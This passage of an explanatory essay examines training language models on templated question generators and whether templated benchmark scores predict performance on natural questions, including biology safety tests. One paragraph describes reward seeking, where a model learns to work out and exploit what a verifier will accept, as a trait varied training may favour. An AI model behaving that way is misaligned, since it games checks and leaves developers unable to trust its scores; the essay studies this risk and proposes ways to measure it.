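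The model may have to work through a chain in order, pick the chain's steps from a list with decoys, put shuffled steps in an order that gives a stated result, or solve several unrelated tasks in one response. The table compares training on these combined tasks with training on the same environments one at a time. Each figure is the average of five scores, for programming, puzzles, long documents, following instructions, and AIME.

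| Training | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 48.2 | 58.8 |
| 50 environments, separate | 50.2 | not tested | not tested |
| 300 environments, separate | 50.4 | 48.8 | 60.1 |
| 50 environments, combined | 50.8 | 50.2 | not tested |
| 300 environments, combined | 51.9 | 51.3 | 61.1 |

Training on 50 combined environments worked at least as well as training on 300 separate ones, on both models for which the comparison exists. On the smaller model the lead is only 0.4 points. Xiang and colleagues also trained that model on chains of two, three, four, five and six steps, and its average scores were 50.8, 50.7, 51.0, 51.2 and 50.7. They interpret these scores as a rise followed by a fall, but the differences could equally be noise of a few tenths of a point, so the 0.4-point lead is best treated as a tie. The larger model's 1.4-point lead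 is more convincing.

The table also fits poorly with the advice to add environments. Going from 50 to 300 separate environments raised the smaller model's average by only 0.2 points. Zeng and colleagues found steady improvement up to 256 environments, but they measured it on held-out environments, where similar training environments can help, and did not compare collection sizes on outside benchmarks. The training runs also differ. The smaller model in the RACES experiments saw 6,400 questions in total, or about 21 per environment when there were 300, which may be too few to learn much from any of them. A language model wrote the candidate environments in that study, whereas people wrote the ones that Zeng and colleagues used.

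The two studies' results may differ because the number of different reasoning patterns matters, and the number of environments is only a rough measure of it. The first few dozen environments would add many new patterns, and later ones would mostly repeat them. Chaining would add patterns that no single environment contains, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, tested this idea more directly by using one generator and varying how rich its questions were. Each question lists facts and rules about invented properties, then gives four candidate conclusions, exactly one of which follows. With ordinary words in place of the invented ones, a question might include "Alice has fur", "Alice is a vertebrate" and "If Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, then Alice is a mammal". To write a question, the program works backwards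 from each conclusion, adding the premises it needs until the proof has the required number of layers, called its depth. In three of the four proofs, it then removes or reverses one premise so that the conclusion no longer follows.

The simplest version allows only rules of the form "if A, then B". Four richer versions add "and", then "not", then "or", then rules about everyone ("anyone who is a cat is a mammal"). Depth and richness are separate settings, so Wang and colleagues could change one while holding the other roughly fixed. They trained Qwen3-4B with its long-reasoning mode off and tested it on eight benchmarks, most of them in mathematics. It averaged 49.4 per cent before training.

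With proofs 12 layers deep (16 for the simplest version), the gain on the benchmarks was 0.5 points for the simplest logic and 8.1 for the richest. The richer versions also took longer to learn, so longer training could have caused the larger gain. To check, the researchers compared models after about 100 training steps each and found gains of 2.3 and 6.3 points, with the versions in between following the same order. With more training, the two simplest versions levelled off at about 52 per cent, while the richest reached 60.1 per cent, a gain of 10.7 points.

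This is a larger gain than Zeng and colleagues got from 400 environments, and it came from a single generator. The two gains are not directly comparable, though, because ProRL-1.5B-v2 had already learned to reason at length, whereas Wang and colleagues' model developed long written reasoning during training. Part of what carried over to the mathematics benchmarks may be the habit of working through a problem before answering. In Wang and colleagues' controls, neither learning from written solutions nor reinforcement learning with rewards unrelated to correctness produced similar gains. The model therefore had to solve the puzzles to improve this much, and practice at writing long answers was not enough.

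Models given the richest training, on proofs of up to 12 or 14 layers, did well on somewhat deeper proofs from the same generator. But at about three times the training depth, their accuracy fell to 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing.

### Where the gains stop

Most of the outside benchmarks in these studies test mathematics, programming or puzzles. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range, including law, medicine and finance. It compares 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning on 16 benchmarks. Most of the models had trained on natural questions in mathematics and programming, not on templates, so the results are only indirect evidence about templates.

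The models gained an average of 2.9 points on subjects they had trained on and lost an average of 3.2 on other subjects. A few extreme cases influence these averages (one model gained 30 points on subjects it had trained on and lost 23 on others), but the medians also show a gain (1.7) and a loss (2.5).

Because the 18 models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 questions. One copy practiced mathematics, one programming, and one subjects that depend on knowledge. Practice in mathematics carried over to programming, and practice in knowledge-based subjects carried over to mathematics. The copies trained on mathematics and programming both got significantly worse at knowledge-based questions.

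If the same holds for templates, a developer shouldn't expect training on Sudoku to improve a model's legal advice. A puzzle can give a model practice in checking its work and tracking many conditions, but it contains no law. Some gains do extend beyond mathematics and code. In the study by Xiang and colleagues, training on combined environments raised the DeepSeek-based model's scores by 4.0 points for following instructions and 3.5 points for answering questions about long documents. Both tasks depend more on attention to detail than on outside knowledge. Training on the separate environments lowered the model's score for following instructions by 1.3 points.

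It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the largest models. The biggest model in these controlled experiments on templates has 14 billion parameters, and the biggest in the survey by Hu and colleagues has 32 billion. Hu and colleagues found that larger models within a family gained more on the subjects they had trained on, with no matching increase elsewhere. They suspect that larger models overfit more easily to their training subjects, but they compared so few families that the pattern could have other causes.

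How much a model gains from templates seems to depend at least as much on its earlier training as on its size. The two largest gains on outside benchmarks, 9.7 and 10.7 points, came from models that had not yet learned to reason at length. Models that already did so, including the two with 14 billion parameters, gained between 2 and 3.5 points. Llama-3.2-3B is an exception because it was not a reasoning model but gained almost nothing. The leading companies' models have had far more training in reasoning than any of these, so adding templates would probably help them less. There is little evidence at that scale. ByteDance reported that puzzles helped its model on ARC-AGI, but they were only a small part of that model's training.

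### What variety costs

Varied training is slower. Wang and colleagues found that the number of training steps needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy grew in proportion to D^γ, where D is the depth of the proofs. The exponent γ was 1.05 for the simplest logic and 2.60 for the richest, so doubling the depth about doubles the training for the simplest and multiplies it by six for the richest. In experiments by Xiang and colleagues, reward also rose more slowly with combined environments than with separate ones. A developer who watched only the reward would have chosen the separate environments, which did worse on the outside benchmarks.

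In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) reproduced this trade-off in tiny four-layer models. They made up 100 "facts", each a pair of symbols, and 10 templates that surround the pair with random filler. Each template has its own rule for the filler, its own positions for the pair, or both. They varied how many templates each fact appeared in during training, then tested the model on facts in templates where it had never seen them, much as a pupil who has only read "Paris is the capital of France" might have to complete "The French capital is".

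All the models eventually recalled the facts perfectly in familiar templates, but this usually took longer when each fact had appeared in more templates. Models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates sometimes never learned to recall it in unfamiliar ones, however long they trained. An intermediate number of templates gave the best results after a short training run, and a high number did after a long one. The symbols have no meaning and the models are tiny, so the numbers don't apply to real systems, but a developer with a fixed training budget also has to choose how many templates to use for each fact.

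Developers can measure the slower progress, but *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026), from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, describes a less visible drawback. The paper gives a mathematical account of why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is checking an answer against the conditions in the question. Another is seeking reward, where a model tries to work out what the verifier will accept and then produces it.

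The numbers from the multiplication experiment may explain why. If a model trains on 51,200 questions from 256 environments, a trick that works in only one environment has about 200 chances to be rewarded, while a habit that works in all of them has 51,200. General reasoning also benefits from variety in this way, which is why variety is useful in training.

When every verifier is sound, the two habits lead to the same answers. For example, a model can pass a sound check for a sorted list only by sorting the list. The gains on outside benchmarks are somewhat reassuring, since a model can't raise its AIME score by guessing what a marker likes. But they don't show which habit produced them, and a model can acquire both. The habits would lead to different answers where a verifier has a loophole or where nobody checks the answer.

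If the prediction is right, faulty verifiers are a more serious problem in a large collection than in a small one. A model that exploits a loophole in a single environment learns one trick, such as handing back an integral unsolved, but a model that exploits loopholes in 20 environments out of 256 could learn that looking for loopholes is worthwhile. None of the template experiments described here measured reward seeking, so the size of the effect in this kind of training is unknown. A developer could estimate it by training one model on 1 environment and another on 256, telling both in the question that the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer, and counting how often each model gives that answer.

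## Do scores on templated questions predict performance on natural ones?

A developer who trains a model on templates can test it on outside benchmarks to see what carried over. Someone who has only the templated score must infer from it how well the model would answer questions that people ask for their own purposes. That inference rests on several assumptions, some much better supported than others.

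### Three inferences from a score to a use

Educational testers have long had to defend the conclusions they draw from scores. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), Kane recommends writing out the full argument from answers to conclusion, including its assumptions, and judging how plausible each part is. On this view, validity belongs to a claim based on a score, so the same test can support one claim but not another.

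*Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for medical teachers, describes four inferences in Kane's scheme. The first is that the examiner's marks accurately record the candidate's performance. The second is that the marks together reflect how she would do across everything the test is meant to cover. The third is that her test performance reflects her performance in real life. The fourth is that her results are a sound basis for a decision, such as whether to let her treat patients.

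Suppose a catering company wants a model to plan its kitchen work because the model scored 90 per cent on *GSM-Symbolic*, a collection of templated questions that includes a cooking template. Even if every answer was marked correctly, the company is making three inferences. It assumes that the model's results on the sampled instances show how well it handles each template, that its results across the templates show how well it has the skill they test, and that this skill will carry over to planning kitchen work.

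| Inference | Claim in this example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| From instances to a template | A model that solves 45 of 50 cooking instances would solve about 90 per cent of the others | Enough instances, drawn at random from the generator |
| From templates to a skill | A model that scores 90 per cent on these 100 templates would do about as well on other grade-school word problems | Templates sampled from a stated range of topics, and similar results on new templates and new wordings |
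| From the skill to real use | A model that is good at word problems would give cooks the right times | Results on questions from cooks, or a trial in a kitchen |

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that are sufficient for an inference from test questions to others of the same kind. The test questions must be independent of the model, drawn independently from one distribution, and numerous enough. A generator meets the last two almost automatically for a single template, though it still has to write more than one or two instances. Gull and colleagues tested eleven models on 15 instances of each engineering template in *EngTrace*. In 58 of the templates, all instances follow the same derivation. The most consistent model solved some instances and failed others on 7 per cent of these 58 templates, and the least consistent did so on 59 per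 cent.

After a model has trained on the templates, its score on some instances of a template still predicts its performance on other instances almost as well. The score is a much less reliable measure of the underlying skill, because a memorised formula works on new instances of the same template but not on other problems.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, uses a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to explain why it is hard to infer a skill from answers to templated questions. Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Until that date, every observation fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two predict different colors for emeralds examined later. Similarly, 5,000 correct answers from 100 templates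 fit both "can do grade-school mathematics" and "can do these 100 kinds of problem in this wording", and so would another 5,000 from the same templates. Only questions for which the two descriptions predict different results, such as questions from new templates, can separate them.

Kane repeats the old rule that a chain of reasoning is "only as strong as its weakest link". Writing more instances of the same templates strengthens only the first inference, which is usually already the strongest.

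Reynolds adds that several inferences may each be well supported but not combine to support a larger conclusion. He imagines a model that answers 90 per cent of questions about supplied legal texts correctly, and a separate study in which lawyers catch 99 per cent of the invented citations in a research tool's memos. These results don't show that the checked memos are reliable, because the tool might leave out the most important case on a fifth of requests. Neither study would detect this, since the first doesn't test searching for cases and the second counts only invented citations. In a similar real case, legal publishers advertised research tools as free of invented content because the tools search a real database, but an evaluation by Varun Magesh and colleagues then found invented or false content in response to more than 17 per cent of queries.

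### How generated questions differ from the ones people ask

Templated questions differ most visibly from natural ones in their wording. *Don't paraphrase, detect! Rapid and Effective Data Collection for Semantic Parsing* (Herzig and Berant, 2019) prints program-written questions next to real ones. The program wrote "river that traverses california and that has the largest length", while a person asked, "What is the longest river in California?" Template authors can add variety by hand. For the hospital benchmark *EHRSQL*, Lee and colleagues collected an average of 21 human phrasings per template, then generated more with software.

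Generated questions also tend to contain all the information the solver needs. Lee and colleagues dropped the template "When did this patient get [slot] today?" because it doesn't specify whether the slot holds a drug or a laboratory test. A nurse might ask a colleague such a question, and the colleague would know from the situation what she meant. The researchers had already told the hospital staff not to submit ambiguous or qualitative questions, so even the questions they collected from people were more precise than ordinary ones. They later reintroduced some ambiguity when they reworded the templates.

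The values in generated questions may cover a different range from real ones, as with the larger numbers in *GSM-Symbolic*. In *EHRSQL*, the current time never changes. Lee and colleagues set it to one minute before midnight on 31 December 2105 to give meaning to expressions like "today" and "this year". At that moment, the records for "today" are almost exactly those of the last 24 hours, and those for "this year" are almost exactly those of the last 365 days. A system that confused these periods would therefore return the right answers in the test, which checks the answers, not the queries. At eight in the morning on a real ward, the same system would include drugs given the night before in its list for today.

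Herzig and Berant compared the mix of tasks in real queries about American geography and scientific papers with the mix in queries that a program had generated for the same two databases. The table gives the percentage of queries with each feature.

| Feature | Geography, real | Geography, generated | Papers, real | Papers, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A negation ("state with no rivers") | 1 | 55 | 1 | 57 |
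| The largest or latest of something | 27 | 14 | 18 | 8 |
| A count | 10 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| "Larger than" a given value | 1 | 6 | 2 | 10 |

A test with the generated mix of questions could give a score far from the model's score on real queries, even if every question were fair. Suppose a model correctly answers 60 per cent of queries with a negation and 95 per cent of the rest. On the generated geography mix, where 55 per cent of queries have a negation, it would score 0.55 × 60 + 0.45 × 95 = 76 per cent. On the real mix, where 1 per cent do, it would score 0.01 × 60 + 0.99 × 95 = 95 per cent. An evaluator with a log of real queries can correct for this by weighting each type of question by how often people ask it.

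Weighting the scores cannot make up for a type of question missing from the test. In 2017, a group including Justin Johnson invited people to write questions about pictures of simple shapes, for which a program had already produced hundreds of thousands of questions. One person asked, "What color is the object with a unique shape?" The group's model, built for the program's questions, had no operation for finding a unique shape, because none of those questions had required one.

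Whole collections can have gaps of this kind. Lee and colleagues tested a database system whose built-in grammar came from Spider, a general benchmark. The grammar could express every query in the rule-based MIMICSQL but the queries for only 107 of the 1,515 answerable validation questions in *EHRSQL*, mainly because it lacked operations for handling time.

### Early comparisons

The picture questions make a clean experiment because people and the program wrote questions about the same images. The program's questions form a dataset called CLEVR, and the human ones form CLEVR-Humans, which *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) describes. Workers on Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks saw example CLEVR questions, then wrote questions that a smart robot would find hard and whose answers CLEVR also used. Three other workers answered each question, and the researchers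 discarded any that most of them got wrong, which left 7,145 test questions and 17,817 for training.

*Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) compares four model designs. The strongest translates a question into a short program, with steps such as finding the red objects and counting them, then runs it on the picture. After training on CLEVR, it answered almost every generated question correctly. The table gives the accuracy of all four designs in per cent. The scores on generated questions come from a version of CLEVR that restricts the colours of some shapes, for which the researchers trained the four designs separately.

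| Design | Generated questions | Human questions | Human questions, after fine-tuning on human questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the question but doesn't see the picture | 55.2 | 27.5 | 36.5 |
| Also sees the picture | 63.7 | 37.7 | 43.2 |
| Can also focus on parts of the picture | 80.3 | 50.4 | 57.6 |
| Writes and runs a program | 96.6 | 54.0 | 66.6 |

All four designs did much worse on the human questions, but their order stayed the same. The generated questions would have correctly predicted which design was best but overestimated how well it would do. The program-writing design led the next best by 16 points on generated questions but by fewer than 4 on human ones.

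Fine-tuning on human questions raised the strongest design's score by 12.6 points. The researchers retrained only the part that turns a question into a program, so the gain came from reading the questions better, for example by learning that "box" means a cube. Many of the remaining errors were on questions that the model's fixed set of steps couldn't express. *FiLM* (2017), a model from the same year with no fixed set of steps, could handle questions about reflections and about objects that block the view of others after fine-tuning, but it still struggled with hypothetical ones. The human questions aren't an ordinary sample, because the workers were trying to defeat a robot, which made their questions harder than usual, and had just read CLEVR questions, which probably made theirs more like CLEVR's.

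Herzig and Berant measured separately how much wording and the task mix reduced accuracy. They studied systems that translate questions into database queries. Training data for these systems is commonly produced by a program that generates formal queries, each with a clumsy English version that paid workers then reword. A model trained on such data answered an average of 51.3 per cent of real questions correctly across the two databases, compared with 84.9 per cent for a model trained on real questions.

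They describe the difference with a formula. If x is the wording of a question and z the formal query behind it, the probability of meeting a particular question is

p(x, z) = p(z) × p(x | z)

Here p(z) is the mix of tasks, and p(x | z) is how people phrase each task. To isolate the effect of phrasing, Herzig and Berant took the formal versions of the real queries, which kept the mix of tasks exact, and had 12 graduate students in language technology reword their clumsy English versions. A model trained on these questions scored about 9 points lower than one trained on what people had actually asked. The total loss was 33.6 points, so on this estimate wording explains a little over a quarter of it and the mix of tasks most of the rest. Wording probably explains a larger share in practice, because ordinary paid workers are less practised at rewording than the students.

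A large part of the loss from the task mix came from missing tasks. The generated data contained the query templates of 77 per cent of the real geography queries, and the model answered 79 per cent of those correctly. It answered only 11 per cent of the real queries whose templates were missing. Its overall accuracy was therefore about

0.77 × 79 + 0.23 × 11 = 63 per cent

On the database of papers, the data covered 64 per cent of the real queries. The model's accuracy was 66 per cent on those and 5 per cent on the others, or about 44 per cent overall. The program also generated many questions that people are unlikely to ask, such as one for the sum of the publication years of all papers on a topic. Herzig and Berant judged 31 of 100 randomly chosen geography examples unlikely to occur.

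To narrow the gap, they started with real questions that had no answers attached and had workers pick the generated query that matched each one. Training on these pairs raised the score to 70.6 per cent, closing more than half the gap.

All these figures come from models trained on generated questions, so they measure how far generated data differ from real data, not how well a score on generated questions would predict a score on real ones. The figures are also old, since the best model in the 2019 study represented words with a method that large language models have since replaced. In the same study, a model using a weaker method lost about 12 points because of differences in wording, compared with 9 for the best model, so better language models were already narrowing that part of the gap.

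*Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) showed that the wording of a template can determine what a test finds. The paper examined tests of whether language software treats men and women differently. Such a test might put "he" and then "she" into the sentence "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTIONAL STATE]" and compare how positive the model rates each version. The researchers reworded published templates while keeping their content similar, for example to "[PERSON] is feeling [EMOTIONAL STATE] due to the situation", and had experts in language technology review the new versions. They tested RoBERTa, a small language model from Facebook, which they fine-tuned for most of the tasks.

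The emotion test had seven original templates and 40 reworded ones, 13 of which led to a different conclusion. Of those 13, nine no longer showed a bias that the original had shown, three showed a bias that the original had not, and one reversed the direction of the bias.

The effect was larger in a test of which traits the model associates with men. With the template "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]", the model linked 22 per cent of positive traits more strongly to men than to women. Changing "is" to "was" raised the figure to 67 per cent, and "can be described as" lowered it to 6 per cent. Someone who used only one of these versions would have reported a strong bias in one direction or the other. Another test, about occupational stereotypes, has roughly two million instances, all from one template. Putting its sentences in the passive voice changed the measured difference between men and women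 from −0.114 to +0.175. The two million instances measured bias precisely for that one sentence pattern but gave very little information about gender bias in general.

*The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022), an independent study from the same time, reached consistent findings with fewer tasks but more models and a wider range of rewordings. Neither study compares templates with natural text. But natural text varies in wording far more than two versions of a template do, so a measurement that changes sign between those versions can't reliably predict results on natural text.

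### Wording in 2026

Gull and colleagues repeated this kind of check with current models and engineering problems. They took three instances of each of the 150 templates in *EngTrace* and had the language model Mistral Large 3 reword all 450. The numbers, units, symbols and formulas had to stay the same. A program rejected 136 rewordings that broke these rules or stayed too close to the original. Engineers then rejected another 39, mostly because the rewording had lost or altered a qualifying phrase that affects the physics or the quantity the question asks for. That left 275 pairs of original and reworded questions from 114 templates.

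Eleven models answered both versions, and none showed a statistically significant change in score. For nine of them, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the change lay within 5 percentage points of zero. The other two, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-2507 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, were measured least precisely, so a change of more than 5 points remains possible.

Gull and colleagues also compared the models' rankings on the two versions, using Kendall's τ. This measure is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Here it was 0.72, which means that about eight of the 55 pairs changed places. Even two separate random draws of original questions typically gave rankings with a τ of only 0.81, because several models had almost the same score and chance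 alone would change their order.

The test gives fairly good evidence that the wording of an engineering template now has little effect on a strong model's score. In the 2022 bias tests, a change of tense was enough to change the result. The difference is partly due to better models and partly due to the tasks. An engineering problem has a correct answer that depends on its numbers, while the bias tests measure small shifts in probability, where one word can matter a great deal.

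The reworded questions still differed from natural ones in most other ways. Each gave every quantity the solver needed, with the same values, and asked for a quantity that a short program could compute. Gull and colleagues say that their test limits how much of the models' performance could come from memorised wording, but not how much could come from memorised methods. The test also left out 36 templates, mostly those tied so closely to a formula that rewording them lost something. An engineer might send a model a photograph of a drainage plan with one of the coefficients missing, and a test of rewording can't show how the model would handle it.

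### Ranking models or judging one

To find out whether a templated score predicts performance on natural questions, a researcher would give the same models both kinds of question on one skill. She would then check separately whether the models rank in the same order and whether their scores are at the same level. In the picture experiment, the models ranked in the same order on both kinds of question, but their scores were at different levels. A company could have used the templated questions to choose between four models, but not to check whether a model reached 90 per cent accuracy on natural questions.

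Even a reliable ranking of models can mislead when people check the models' work afterwards. Reynolds gives the example of lawyers who review drafts from several systems and on average catch most of the errors. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a weak system makes an error in 20 per cent of its drafts, mainly by inventing cases, and the lawyers catch 95 per cent of these errors. A strong system makes an error in only 10 per cent of its drafts, mainly by leaving out important cases, and the lawyers catch half of these errors. If the lawyers review equal numbers of drafts from each system, they catch 80 per cent of the errors overall, but errors remain in 1 per cent of the weak system's drafts and 5 per cent of the strong system's.

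| System | Drafts with an error | Errors the lawyers catch | Final memos with an error | Prediction from the average catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 95% | 1% | 4% |
| Strong | 10% | 50% | 5% | 2% |

The benchmark result that the strong system makes fewer errors is correct, and so is the figure of 80 per cent. Together they predict that the strong system will produce better memos after review, but it produces worse ones. To find this out, the firm has to record which errors the lawyers catch for each system separately.

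### Sequence questions in biology safety assessments

Developers test their models' knowledge of biology partly because a model that can help a scientist design an experiment might also help someone make a biological weapon. The results help developers decide on safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* reports that the model of the same name, which has extra training in biology, met the company's threshold for "High" capability in biological and chemical evaluations but fell below "Critical". A decision about safeguards is the fourth inference in Kane's scheme and usually rests on many tests. Templated questions about DNA are among the cheapest to produce.

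The best-known set is part of LAB-Bench, a 2024 benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse that covers many kinds of biological research. Its SeqQA section has 600 multiple-choice questions about reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. In 2026 FutureHouse and Edison Scientific published a successor, which Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) describe in *LABBench2*. They note that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others had nearly reached the maximum score, or beaten human experts, on parts of the original.

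The new sequence section, SeqQA2, is an ordinary templated test. A biologist wrote 20 templates, and a program expanded each into 20 questions with different sequences or data. In some questions, the model must design primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark where a copying reaction begins. Many designs can work, so the verifier simulates the reaction with the model's primers and checks the result.

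A high score is good evidence that a model can answer other questions from the same templates, since each template has 20 instances. It is weaker evidence that the model can do sequence work in general. If answers within a template are as strongly correlated as in grade-school mathematics, the 400 questions provide about as much information as 40 to 60 independent ones. The model may also have scored well using methods that require little biological understanding. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), on an AI system for analysing biological data, explains that many SeqQA2 questions reduce to fixed operations on sequences. The system breaks a question into steps and runs a program for each.

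That ability is useful, but existing DNA software already performs many of these operations for anyone who knows which one to choose. So a high score shows that a model can save its user from learning to use that software, but not that it could guide an inexperienced person through a laboratory procedure, which involves choosing materials, noticing that something has gone wrong and working out why. *LifeSciBench*, a benchmark from OpenAI, argues that neither version of LAB-Bench tests expert judgement thoroughly, so it includes tasks that call for scientific judgement. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* similarly classes LAB-Bench as a test of knowledge and reasoning, and says that many real scientific tasks demand more.

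The same models scored 26 to 46 points lower on the more realistic successor to LAB-Bench than on the original. Laurent and colleagues attribute this to open-ended answers in place of multiple choice, and to questions that require the model to find information or read it from a file. The questions themselves also changed, so it is unclear from these figures how much each change contributed. Nor does the drop measure the difference between templated and natural questions, because the sequence sections of both versions are largely formulaic. The new version does show that a template can be made more realistic. For many types of question, the test's user can choose whether to put the DNA sequence in the question, supply it in a file, or leave the model to find it.

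SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, saw a related pattern when it tested a developer's unreleased model in April 2026. The model scored higher than every human expert on tests of knowledge, while its results on tests that required a series of computer tasks were strong but "less conclusive". The tests were not templated, but they show the same contrast between answering well-posed questions and doing a job.

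A low score on sequence questions might seem to show that a model is safe, at least in this respect. But it can have causes that have nothing to do with the model's ability:

- **Strict marking.** *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* finds that the official verifier can reject an answer because of its units, rounding or sequence format, even when the analysis is largely right. A manual check also found several design questions with more than one valid answer, including answers that the verifier might not accept. Each template makes up 5 per cent of the test, so a fault of this kind in three templates could cost a competent model up to 15 points.
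- **The form of the prompt.** The multiple-choice version offers "Insufficient information" as an option. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), on a search tool for the life sciences, reports that a prompt with an empty space for search results makes models more likely to choose it.
- **Missing tools.** A model that can't run programs has to work through a long DNA sequence letter by letter, and may fail at a task that it could do easily with a few lines of code.
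- **Safety filters.** Developers often add filters that block biological content. SecureBio had them switched off for its assessment. A test with the filters on measures the model and the filters together.

Even if an evaluator rules all of these out and the model really is bad at manipulating sequences, this is weak evidence that it can't help someone cause harm. Failing a test of one step rules out success at the whole task only if the step is necessary and the user has no other way to do it. Here the user could do it with ordinary software, and the model might be very good at the parts that software can't do, such as explaining why an experiment failed.

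In a safety assessment, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it may end the investigation, while a score that is too high leads to further tests that can correct it. A developer who uses sequence questions therefore has good reason to read the failed answers and rerun the test with tools before treating a low score as reassuring.

The developer can also study the outcome directly instead of building a long argument from templated scores to laboratory work. For example, it could give some inexperienced people access to the model and others only ordinary internet search, then compare how far each group gets with a harmless laboratory procedure. Reynolds calls this replacement. Such a trial begins a new, narrower argument from evidence closer to the real use, so it doesn't make the sequence questions any more valid. It is also too slow and expensive to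 repeat for every new model, whereas templated questions take minutes to run. If a developer gave the templated questions to every model that went through a trial, the results would gradually show whether models with higher templated scores give more help in the laboratory.
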